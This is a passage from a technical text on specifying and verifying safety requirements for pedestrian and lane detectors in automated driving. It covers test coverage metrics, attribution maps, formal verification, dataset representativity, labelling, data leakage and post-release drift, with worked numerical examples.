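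Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold *t*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a six-neuron network in which the same input covers four neurons at a threshold of 0 and one at a threshold of 0.75. Coverage also depends on what counts as a neuron. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in their copy of Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 in theirs, probably because the first team counted each image filter once and the second counted it at every position in the image. A requirement for "90% neuron coverage" would therefore mean little unless it specified both the threshold and how to count neurons.

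Researchers have since proposed many variants, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists by year. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others count outputs outside the range seen in training.

No evidence shows that any particular level of coverage is sufficient for a driving function. A team could still justify a minimum level if higher coverage reliably correlated with finding more faults, but most studies have found that it does not.

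Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard adversarial attack algorithms so that the altered images also activated more neurons. They produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of them for steering. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found no useful link between coverage and robustness, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

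In the most relevant study for driving, *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested a person detector on pictures of crowds. They altered the pictures with natural changes, such as different brightness, and with computed attacks, then retrained the detector on those that made it perform much worse. Its mean average precision improved by between 26% and 64% relative to the original detector, depending on the type of robustness. They found no evidence that keeping only the pictures that also increased neuron coverage helped.

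*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) objects to judging coverage by the number of faults found, because a test set consisting only of attacks may find many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. This is a fair criticism of studies that count only attacks, although Pavlitskaya and colleagues also used natural changes. But if coverage is not meant to predict faults, its supporters need another reason to believe that high coverage makes a car safer.

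Kim and colleagues also examined Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer measure based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. For one neuron, it is the variance of the outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a value of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though more tests have been run. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, the tester keeps all four and gets 62.5, but if they come last, the tester ignores them and gets 100. In experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

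Another problem with every measure of this kind is that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases (*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, 2024). In the zebra-crossing example, the town-centre images activate the network's neurons that respond to stripes. If training never produced neurons that respond to a pedestrian on a plain road, there are none to count as uncovered, and coverage could reach 100% without any test of this dangerous case.

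### Combinations of neuron activations

A single neuron usually has little influence on the result, so Cheng and colleagues count combinations instead. They treat each neuron in a chosen layer as on or off and record which combinations of *k* neurons the images produce:

k-activation coverage = combinations observed / ( C(c, k) · 2ᵏ )

Here *c* is the number of neurons in the layer, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the test set has two images.

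| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | On | On | Off |
| Image 2 | Off | On | On |

Every neuron is on at least once, so ordinary neuron coverage is 100%. The three pairs of neurons each have four possible on/off combinations, which makes 12 in total. Each of the two images produces three combinations, and none overlap, so pair coverage is 6/12, or 50%.

A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible on/off patterns, far too many to test. Testing only pairs of neurons reduces this to 130,560 combinations, and testing triples reduces it to about 22 million. The layer should be close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to larger features such as wheels or heads.

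A threshold for pair coverage is hard to interpret. Any image produces one of the four combinations for every pair, so the first image always scores 25%, even if it is black. The maximum is also unknown, because two neurons that respond to opposite features may never be on together. Cheng and colleagues propose the measure without testing whether it predicts faults, and a finer measure does not necessarily predict them better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a finer measure, modelled on one of the strictest forms of code coverage, that also accounts for how neurons affect one another. Across 200 test sets, its correlation with the share of attack images was −0.54.

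Another measure from Cheng and colleagues is more useful for finding odd images. Images of the same scenario should activate a similar number of neurons. Testers sort the images into groups by that number, find the largest group, and calculate the share of images outside that group and the two next to it. If this share is 10% for 1,000 images of a dry, straight road, engineers have 100 images to check. Some may have wrong labels, and others may show a condition that the team forgot to list.

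### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output. To make one by occlusion, a tester covers a small patch of the image, runs the network again and records its confidence in the correct class. The tester repeats this for every position of the patch. The positions where confidence falls below a chosen limit are called "hot".

Cheng and colleagues derive two scores from such a map:

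attribution precision = hot positions on the object / all hot positions

sensitive share = hot positions on the object / all positions on the object

In their example, a pedestrian occupies 30 positions. Nine positions are hot, and five of these are on the pedestrian, all on the head. Attribution precision is 5/9, or 0.56, so almost half of the hot positions are in the background. The sensitive share is 5/30, or 0.17. This fairly low share is good because it means that covering most parts of the body does not prevent detection. But the map is a reason to test the detector on pedestrians whose heads are hidden, for instance behind a sign.

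A team could require an attribution precision of at least 0.8 for 95% of detected pedestrians. This would catch some networks that depend on the background, but it has weaknesses. A network that can use either the stripes or the person may remain confident when the tester covers only one of them, so the map shows neither. If no single patch lowers the confidence enough, there are no hot positions and the score becomes 0/0, even though the detector may be excellent. The background can also be legitimate evidence, since people use the road and the movement of traffic to recognise a distant cyclist.

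Even a perfect score would show only where the important pixels are. If a network responded to the reflective strips on a construction worker's jacket, every hot position would be on the worker, but the network might still miss the same worker without the jacket.

Occlusion maps are strictly black-box measures, because they need only inputs and outputs. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) also lists white-box versions, which use gradients to calculate how strongly the output reacts to each pixel. In a requirement, both versions are used to suggest a suspicious cue. Engineers then have to remove the cue from real or simulated scenes and measure recall again.

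### Searching for a concept

Researchers use concept analysis to look for things that people can name, such as a digit or a head, in a network's activations. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector. Without changing the network, researchers train a small linear detector to predict from this vector whether the concept is present. The detector's weights are the concept embedding, a direction in activation space that separates, for example, inputs that contain a 3 from inputs that do not.

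Schwalbe and Schels tried this on a traffic-sign classifier with 15 classes and an accuracy of 98.2%. Five of the classes were speed limits, and they searched for the digits of those limits. For the digit "3", the detector examined windows of 3 × 4 positions in the network's third convolutional layer, which still preserves the rough layout of the image. A smaller window would not have covered the whole digit, and the lower half of a 3 looks like the lower half of a 5.

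They compared the area where the detector placed the digit with its true area, using the set intersection over union:

set IoU = total overlap over all images / total area covered by either one over all images

This is the IoU from the output requirements above, with the intersections and unions each summed over the test set before dividing. They tried several losses, the error measures that training is meant to reduce. They also tried pretraining the concept detector on the simpler task of deciding whether a single window contained the digit. The table gives the mean of ten runs for four of the losses.

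| Loss | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap loss adapted from earlier work | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| Set IoU used directly as the loss | 0.264 | 0.325 |

If the predicted and true areas have the same total size, a score of 0.473 means that about 64% of each overlaps the other. A score of 0.094 means that about 17% does.

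The sign classifier was the same in every row and column, so the differences are due entirely to the search. A team that had tried only cross-entropy without pretraining might have concluded that the network had hardly learned the digit. A low score therefore does not prove that a concept is missing, because the search may have been poor.

The higher score shows that the layer contains information about where the "3" is, in a form that a linear detector can partly recover, but not that the classifier uses this information. The network could recognise a 30 km/h sign from some other detail and still represent the digit in its activations. Schwalbe and Schels mention that this can be examined by calculating how much the output changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the concept, but they did not report this value for the digit. A simpler check is to edit the "3" in test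 images into an "8" and count how often the answer changes from 30 to 80.

The experiment is also an easy case. Digits on signs have a standard shape and position, so Schwalbe and Schels could label them automatically. They left the harder problem of pedestrians to future work. A head or a leg varies much more, and someone would have to label it in many images.

A usable requirement would have to specify the concept, the layer, the search procedure and the test images. It could then set a minimum score for every digit and require a test that the output depends on that digit. There is no basis yet for choosing 0.4 rather than 0.6 as the minimum, so the scores are more useful for comparison. If the digit "3" scored 0.47 and "8" scored 0.10 with the same search, engineers would have a good reason to collect more signs with an 8. Concepts can also serve as terms in logical rules, such as "a head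 belongs to a person" (see the discussion of domain knowledge).

### Proving limits on the output

Formal verification calculates what a network can output for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. A very small network shows how this works. Its only input is a brightness *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two neurons, each of which replaces negative values with 0:

a = max(0, 2x)

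b = max(0, 2x − 1)

output = a − b

The simplest method carries the range through the network one layer at a time. Neuron *a* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and neuron *b* between 0 and 0.2. The output, *a* − *b*, therefore lies between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. If the requirement is an output of at least 0.5, this proves that the network meets it over the given range.

The network would satisfy a requirement of at least 0.7, because the true range is 0.8 to 1.0, but this method would fail to show it. The method combined the lowest value of *a* with the highest value of *b*, which cannot occur together because *a* is lowest at *x* = 0.4 and *b* is highest at *x* = 0.6.

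An exact method considers the case where a neuron is at 0 separately from the case where it is above 0, so each additional neuron can double the number of cases. Even with the smaller count of 1,560 neurons, the DAVE-2 steering network would have up to 2¹⁵⁶⁰ cases. Solvers can rule out many of them early, but a team should confirm that a solver can handle its network before writing a requirement that depends on one. Schwalbe and Schels suggest removing weak connections and splitting the network at layers that people can interpret, so that engineers can verify smaller parts.

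Verification suits the local robustness property defined earlier. A requirement might read: "For at least 95% of the stated test images, the verifier shall prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel causes the detector to stop detecting a pedestrian." The team should report separately the images for which the verifier found such a change, which are definite failures, and those for which it reached no answer, as with the limit of 0.7 above.

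Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests, but only for the property it covers. Without a complete specification of what a pedestrian is, nobody can prove that a network detects every pedestrian. The zebra-crossing network could get a perfect result, because tiny changes in brightness leave the stripes in place. Retraining or compressing the network requires a new proof.

### Choosing a model that engineers can inspect

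A team can avoid many of these difficulties if a simpler model is good enough. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes such a case from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Porsche. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and a learned model classifies the road as dry or not. The chassis control then adapts to the available grip.

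In an earlier version, the chassis control limited the effect of a wrong answer so strongly that the model was rated only QM. Porsche wanted more benefit from the function and considered relaxing these limits. The model then received an ASIL B safety requirement that it shall not report "dry" when the road is not dry. The opposite error only makes the car more cautious, so it violates no safety goal.

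Instead of a neural network, the developers used a method called adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation. It works as follows:

1. Conventional software converts the sound into a list of features.
2. Training produces a prototype for each class, which is a typical list of features for that kind of road.
3. While driving, a polynomial adjusts the "dry" prototype to the current situation.
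4. The model measures the distance between the new sound and the adjusted prototype. It reports "dry" if the distance is below a threshold and "not dry" otherwise.

The prototypes have the same form as the processed sound, so acoustics experts could check whether they looked like a dry or a wet road. The engineers could also see where the boundary between dry and wet lay. Burton and colleagues report that small changes in the features could not cause large changes in the output, so they needed fewer field tests.

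Testers can use the geometry to calculate a safety margin by hand. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the sound of a wet road is 8 from the "dry" prototype. The model cannot classify the road as dry unless the features change by more than 3, in any direction. If the polynomial can also move the prototype by up to 1, the guaranteed margin is 2. A requirement could set a minimum margin for all recorded wet roads, and testers could check it without a special solver. The requirement would apply to the features rather than the raw sound, so the team would have to analyse the conversion from sound to features separately.

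The simple model did not generalise well to completely new road surfaces. In some situations, the polynomial also moved the "dry" prototype slightly towards the wet sounds, which increased the risk of the dangerous error. Engineers could find this second weakness because they could inspect the polynomial. Burton and colleagues proposed additional checks for uncertain and unfamiliar sounds, and recommended that an independent party assess their argument. They published no error rates, so the case does not show that the model was accurate enough for ASIL B, only that a readable model makes the argument easier.

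The solution will not work for most camera functions. The road-surface model has two classes and a safe answer when the result is uncertain, while a pedestrian detector must handle far more variation, and the car cannot brake at every uncertain detection. The case is a good reason to extend Salay and Czarnecki's decision gate, where the team considers whether programmed software would be acceptable. If it would not, the team should next consider whether an inspectable model would be, and record the measured loss in performance before choosing a neural network.

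### Which measures can have a pass threshold

According to Schwalbe, any method that produces safety evidence must measure what the claim needs, be known to work, and be applied correctly by the team. Few white-box measures meet these conditions well enough to serve as pass/fail criteria for a model.

| Measure | Pass threshold | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage and NLC | No | Look for images that activate neurons the tests have missed |
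| Coverage of combinations | No | Compare test sets for the same network and layer |
| Attribution precision | No | Review every detection below a chosen value, such as 0.5 |
| Concept score | Not yet | Compare concepts under one fixed search, then test whether the output depends on them |
| Formal verification | Yes, for a precise property and a stated set of inputs | Require a minimum share of proved cases and examine every failure |
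| Distance margin in a prototype model | Yes | Require a minimum margin on recorded dangerous cases |

A pass threshold for neuron coverage could even do harm. Developers under time pressure would look for the easiest way to reach it, and the results of Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that this might produce stranger test images that reveal fewer faults.

Measures without a pass threshold can still appear in the requirements as work the team must do. For attribution maps, engineers might be required to examine all detections with a precision below 0.5, record the suspected cue and test the detector without that cue. If they confirm that the detector depends on zebra crossings, they add an output requirement, such as a recall of at least 93% for pedestrians more than 10 m from a crossing.

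## Specifying the data and the scenarios they must cover

Requirements on a model's outputs lead to requirements on the data. For example, a minimum recall for pedestrians away from zebra crossings is of little use if the test set contains only a few dozen such pedestrians.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives data sets their own V-shaped lifecycle, from requirements through design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm (2025), lists the nine properties that teams should turn into data requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativity, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Representativity and completeness are the hardest to specify because both depend on conditions on the road.

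### From the operational design domain to data requirements

ISO 34503 (2023) gives engineers a common vocabulary for the operational design domain, grouped into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as other traffic. It also defines a target operational domain, the conditions that the vehicle may encounter in actual use. For example, a system designed for dry roads will eventually encounter rain, so rain belongs to its target domain but not to its design domain. The team then needs rain images to test whether the system detects that it has left its design domain, but not to measure how well it drives in rain.

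Layered scene models help a team list attributes without forgetting whole groups of them. Gerrit Bagschik and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig proposed a widely used model with five layers. The right-hand column below adds invented data requirements for a pedestrian detector.

| Layer | Example of an attribute | Possible data requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Road shape and surface | Bend | At least 2,000 images from bends |
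| Traffic infrastructure | Type of crossing | All types used in the sales region |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks | At least 50 different sites |
| Objects | Pedestrian's posture | Standing, walking, running, sitting, fallen |
| Environment | Height of the sun | At least 2,000 images with the sun below 10° |

Bagschik and colleagues wrote their model as an ontology, a formal list of concepts and of the rules that connect them. A computer can combine the concepts into scenes and use the rules to leave out impossible scenes, such as one with a zebra crossing on a German motorway.

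To turn an attribute into a data requirement, the team splits it into values, estimates how often each value occurs on the road, and sets a minimum number of images for each. Every image then needs a tag for every attribute so that the result can be checked. If a team chooses "night" as a single value, 5,000 images of lit town streets satisfy a requirement that was meant to include unlit country roads. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the boundaries between values to other standards or to expert judgement.

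### Why representative data cover rare cases badly

A data set is representative if each condition appears in it as often as it does on the road. It has good coverage if it contains enough examples of every condition, including the rare ones. A data set of practical size can rarely have both properties.

Suppose heavy snow occurs in 0.1% of driving. A representative set of 100,000 images then contains 100 with snow. Even if the detector made no mistakes on those 100, the team could only claim with 95% confidence that its error rate in snow is below about 3%. A representative set with 10,000 snow images would need 10 million images in total.

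The team could instead build an enriched set of 10,000 snow images and 90,000 others. The next table compares the two sets for a detector that fails on 20% of snow images and 1% of the rest.

| | Representative set | Enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| Images with snow | 100 | 10,000 |
| Other images | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| Expected errors in snow | 20 | 2,000 |
| Expected errors elsewhere | 999 | 900 |
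| Average error rate | 1.02% | 2.90% |

The enriched set gives a reliable error rate for snow, but its average is almost three times the rate on the road. Engineers can correct the average by reweighting, in which each image counts by

weight = share of the condition on the road / share of the condition in the data

Here a snow image counts 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 and any other image 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, which brings the average back to 1.02%.

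Reweighting takes little effort, but its accuracy depends on the assumed frequencies. If snow actually occurs in 1% of driving, the true average is 1.19%. Large weights can also let a few unusual images determine the result. For example, if 30% of driving is at night but only 3% of the data is, every night image counts ten times. Reweighting also can't supply missing images.

The other usual approach is to keep separate sets, a representative one for the overall error rate and an enriched one for each dangerous condition, each with its own limit. This costs more because the team has to find and label additional images. Targeted collection also adds bias. If all 10,000 snow images come from one weekend in one town, they show the same streets, the same kind of snow and probably many of the same people. A requirement should therefore specify the number of places, days and individual pedestrians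 as well as images. Separate sets still seem better for safety claims, because a wrong guess about how often it snows does not affect the measured error rate in snow.

### Measuring representativity

A simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ | share in the data − share on the road |

The sum runs over all conditions. If the road has 70% clear weather, 20% rain and 10% fog, and the data have 80%, 15% and 5%, then D = ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the data and the road have no condition in common.

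The distance D barely changes when the data omit a rare condition. D may be as low as 0.001 even if the data contain no heavy snow, so a limit on D can't replace a minimum number of images for each dangerous condition.

The frequencies on the road are also uncertain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues review earlier methods that took them from maps, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases, and then treated them as known. Their own method combines an expected share with observations:

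estimated share = (*n*₀ · expected share + number observed) / (*n*₀ + number of observations)

The prior strength *n*₀ is the number of observations the expectation is worth. Suppose experts expect rain in 20% of trips, but it rained in only 10 of 100 recorded trips. The estimate is 10.5% if *n*₀ is 5 and 11.7% if *n*₀ is 20. Calculating with both values gives the team a range for D. If the range is wide, the team needs more observations from the road.

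Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented set of 1,600 scenarios. Five attributes with two values each, such as day or night, give 32 conditions. They deliberately over-represent difficult scenarios, for example by weighting adverse weather by 1.4 and urban roads by 1.3. D still lies between 0.001 and 0.005, which they interpret to mean that the set is highly representative.

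This result seems to be circular. D shrinks almost in proportion to *n*₀, so it would be about zero if the experts' expectation had no weight. That happens only if the road observations have the same shares as the scenario set, and the example appears to use the set's own counts as the observations. Comparing the set directly with the expected road frequencies, using the shares and weights in the paper, gives a D of about 0.11, so the deliberate oversampling is easy to see once the road data are independent of the set. The method may still be sound, but a team must estimate the road frequencies from recordings other than the ones it is judging. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the problem of this shared origin to future work, along with a comparison on realistic data.

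Aviation is moving in the same direction. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a process that checks simulated aircraft data first for mismatched frequencies and then for missing conditions. The process follows planned guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, which calls for statistical tests of whether the data fit the prescribed frequencies. In large sets, such tests can detect differences that hardly matter. With a million independent images, a test would reject a set with 10.1% rain when the target is 10.0%. The team therefore has to decide how large a mismatch is acceptable, because a significance test does not determine this.

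This evidence does not validate representativity scores for road vehicles, because neither the invented scenarios nor the simulated aircraft data show that models trained or tested on sets with a lower distance have more accurate safety estimates on real roads. For now, the scores are useful for finding gaps, but a pass threshold would be arbitrary.

Even a huge fleet can supply too little data from the worst conditions. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, but drivers choose when to switch such a system on, and many may drive themselves in heavy rain.

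### Counting combinations of conditions

Many failures occur only when two or more conditions combine, such as a low sun and a wet road. Covering every combination is impractical, because ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes appears at least once in the data. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes, and each has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs to cover.

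A small set of images can cover every pair of attribute values, because each image has a value for all ten attributes and so covers 45 pairs. Covering all 1,125 pairs takes more than 25 images, since some pairs inevitably repeat, but a few dozen can be enough. Full pairwise coverage is a very weak requirement on its own, because testing a detector on so few images is not enough to justify trusting it.

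Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by requiring a minimum number of images for each combination. The group used a similar count for combinations of neurons, as described above, but here the combinations are driving conditions that experts have listed. For combinations of *k* values, the measure is

k-projection coverage = Σ min(images found, images required) / Σ images required

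The sums run over all possible combinations of *k* values. If a pair requires 100 images and the set has 250, only 100 count, so extra images of sunny motorways cannot make up for missing images of night-time crossings. The required number is normally the product of weights that experts give to the individual values. If "night" has weight 10 and "child" has weight 20, the set needs 200 images of children at night. If each of the 1,125 pairs required 100 images, a team would need at least 2,500 images.

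Experts can also add rules that remove impossible combinations, such as falling snow inside a tunnel. Without these rules, coverage could never reach 100%. In an example with 20 attributes of three values each, Cheng and colleagues count 3,486,784,401 combinations of all 20 attributes but only 1,710 pairs of values. They also built a prototype that chooses the missing scenarios and generates images of them to test a system that detects the car in front.

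A related measure, set difference coverage, compares two data sets. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of combinations in the test data that do not occur in the training data. If the test set contains 1,000 different pairs and 50 of them never occur in training, the value is 0.05. Those 50 pairs are a good place to look for errors, and developers can apply the same comparison to recordings from the road. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage of combinations produced a better model, but a model that performs better on average does not necessarily make fewer dangerous errors.

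Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need a combination of three conditions, such as a low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothing, even if the data include every pair of those conditions. Raising *k* to 3 would require 15,000 combinations in the example with ten attributes. Coverage also ignores variety within a value, so 100 images of the same child at night count as much as images of 100 different children at night.

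The most serious gap is an attribute that nobody listed. If "clothing" is missing from the list, a dataset without construction workers, such as SMIRK's development data, can still reach 100% coverage, and raising *k* doesn't help. The team has to extend the list by examining errors, consulting people who know the roads and using lists of hard cases from past failures.

### Four data properties at a pedestrian crossing

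The AMLAS method groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) applies these properties to the data for a pedestrian detector in an automated car. The car drives in British towns by day, in varying weather, and must stop if a pedestrian is on a crossing. The detector must find the pedestrian from 50 m away so that the car can stop comfortably from 60 km/h.

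They derived 14 data requirements from this and compared them with JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrian videos. One relevance requirement reads: "Crossings included in data samples shall be of a type found on UK roads."

| Property | Meaning | Requirements in the example | Result for JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the vehicle and its surroundings | British crossings and pedestrians; similar camera and camera position | The camera is suitable, but the videos come from North America and Eastern Europe and show no pelican crossings, which have traffic lights |
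| Completeness | The data contain all the conditions that matter | Weather, types of pedestrian, distances, hidden pedestrians, effects of camera faults | No fog, sunsets, running pedestrians or camera faults; most pedestrians are too close |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct | Every pedestrian labelled; each box contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large | No information on how anyone checked the labels |
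| Balance | No class or feature has too few examples | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | Little information and no control |

The distance requirement shows why it helps to trace data back to the vehicle. Distant pedestrians are small in the image, and the example network detected small pedestrians least reliably. Gauerhof and colleagues measured the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several rates of false positives. It was 47% for unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, but 7% for those between 200 and 400 pixels. Most of the JAAD images therefore show the easier task of detecting pedestrians when the car is already too close to stop comfortably.

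Tags can overstate what a dataset covers. In images tagged as snow, the miss rate for small unobstructed pedestrians was 39%, lower than in the set as a whole. These images had snow on the ground but none in the air. A coverage table would count them as snow, although nothing in them blocks the camera's view.

All five completeness requirements specify a "sufficient" range without giving a number, so a tester can't verify them. This is a common weakness. Ten experts interviewed for *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* described a lack of guidelines for selecting data and of ways to measure whether it has the right variety. Jakobsson and Rohacova (2024) found in *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems* that a carmaker and its suppliers had no industry standard to agree on. AMLAS doesn't fill this gap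 because, as Borg and colleagues note, each organisation must decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

A verifiable version of the distance requirement might read, "The test set shall contain at least 1,000 different pedestrians between 40 m and 60 m from the camera, at no fewer than 50 British crossings." The numbers would still need a justification, but a reviewer could count the pedestrians and challenge the choice of 1,000.

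The stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues goes further in one respect, by requiring samples for every viable combination of six attributes, including rain, fog and damage to the sign. Each attribute has three or four values, which gives up to 1,728 combinations, compared with 183 pairs of values. At 100 images per combination, the team would need up to 172,800 images, which is expensive but possible for a component with so few attributes.

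Paterson and colleagues' balance requirement is for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. This contradicts representativity, because speed limits are far more common on the road than warnings about wild animals. The team in the example removed some of the speed-limit images and merged the rare animal signs into one class. That is reasonable for training a stop-sign detector, but the merged class hides any difference between the animal signs, and error rates from a balanced set must be reweighted to estimate error rates on the road. According to Paterson and colleagues, verification data need not be balanced and should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

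### How good the labels must be

Labelling errors limit how accurately a test can measure a detector's performance. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the labellers miss 20, most of them distant or half hidden. The detector finds 970 of the 980 labelled pedestrians and 5 of the 20 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall is 99.0%, but its true recall is 97.5%, and the five unlabelled pedestrians it found count as false positives. The true miss rate is about two and a half times the measured one because detectors tend to overlook the same pedestrians that people do.

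Labellers also change their minds. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels agreed with their first only 81% of the time. The figure doesn't carry over to road images, because the subject of a web page is probably more open to interpretation than the outline of a pedestrian, but labels for road images may well change for the same reason. People refine their idea of a category as they see more examples, so someone who has labelled thousands of images may start to label a person pushing a bicycle differently. Kulesza and colleagues found that a tool for structured labelling made people more consistent.

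A team can reduce the problem with written rules for doubtful cases, such as people on scooters, in wheelchairs or reflected in shop windows. These rules record what the developers mean by "pedestrian", so they are also part of the partial specification that Salay and Czarnecki call for. The team should also have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first labels, and set a minimum level of agreement for pedestrians near the car's path.

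Small errors in the labelled boxes also matter. The crossing requirements allow a labelled box to be 10% too wide and 10% too tall, so the label for a pedestrian who fills 40 × 100 pixels could be 44 × 110 pixels. A detector that drew a perfect box would then score an IoU of only 0.83, which would pass a limit of 0.5 but fail a limit of 0.85.

Software now produces many of the labels. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33% to 36% reduction in manual work when a large segmentation model draws the outlines and people correct them. However, the labelling model and the detector may have learned similar weaknesses. If both overlook pedestrians in dark clothing, the test will show no error. The requirement for double labelling should therefore specify that the second person starts from the unlabelled image.

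### Keeping training and test data apart

A test measures performance on new situations only if the test images differ substantially from the training images. Randomly splitting video frames does not ensure this. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames, so adjacent frames look almost the same. If a team randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training, 96% of the test frames will have at least one adjacent frame in the training set.

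The team should split whole drives instead, but cars often return to the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of two public data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings shared locations. When researchers separated the locations, systems that draw maps from camera images performed significantly worse. Another group searched for leaks by computing a short fingerprint of every image and looking for near matches.

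A data requirement could state that no street, recording day or identifiable person may occur in both the training and test sets. Separating streets matters most for lane detection, and separating people matters most for pedestrian detection. The sets must also stay separate as development continues. If developers look at the test errors and collect similar images for training, the test set gradually becomes part of development and the team needs a new one.

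### What synthetic data can replace

Simulators and image generators can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. In the stop-sign example, the team had too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest artificially hiding parts of pedestrians and using image generators to change the weather, but for British crossings they prefer new recordings to synthetic images.

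Synthetic images easily fill gaps in a coverage table, but the rain in them may lack the drops on the lens or the glare from wet asphalt that cause real errors. A model may also learn to recognise traces left by the image generator. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends validating the system on data from the same chain of sensors and processing that it will use in operation. For a road vehicle, this would rule out a final test on synthetic images alone.

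A team can find out how far to trust its synthetic images by recreating real scenes. Suppose it has 500 real images of pedestrians in heavy rain and builds a synthetic copy of each. If the detector misses 3% of the pedestrians in the copies but 9% in the originals, the copies are too easy and can't support a claim about the detector's performance in rain. If the miss rates agree and the misses occur in the same scenes, the team has some reason to rely on synthetic rain for scenes it has not recorded. In either case, coverage tables should list real and synthetic images separately.

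### Drift after release

A data set describes the road at the time of recording. Later, new kinds of vehicle appear, towns change their crossings, and camera lenses get scratched. Suppose e-scooter riders grow from 0.1% to 2% of road users, and a detector misses 10% of them but 1% of everyone else. Its average miss rate rises only from 1.01% to 1.18%, but for the same number of road users, it misses twenty times as many e-scooter riders. The average barely reflects this change, so the team needs to track each condition for which it set a data requirement.

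Vehicles on the road have no labels to check the network's outputs against. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, teams can watch for indirect signs of error, such as a shift in the network's internal features, a fall in its confidence, or inputs that a separate detector flags as unlike the training data. Engineers can later label a selection of recordings and measure the real error rate. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) also proposes using such a detector alongside suitable training data, because no data set will contain everything.

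The indirect signs can raise false alarms and can also miss real errors. A new camera supplier may shift the internal features without causing any errors. A detector that confidently mistakes e-scooter riders for signposts gives no warning, and engineers will keep missing confident errors like this if they collect only the images that the vehicle flagged. A requirement for data after release should therefore include a random sample of ordinary driving, labelled at fixed intervals. It should also state which change triggers a review, such as a condition becoming twice as common as the team assumed.

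## Setting the amount of test evidence

A lane detector that finds 10 out of 10 markings has a measured recall of 100%, but a detector that finds only 80% of markings in the long run would also get a perfect score in about one test in nine. Lee (2015) pointed out in *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements* that engineers often state requirements as fixed values although the evidence for them is uncertain. "Recall above 0.910" is therefore incomplete without a confidence level and a sampling rule that states what counts as one sample, how testers choose samples and when the test ends.

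### How many samples a limit needs

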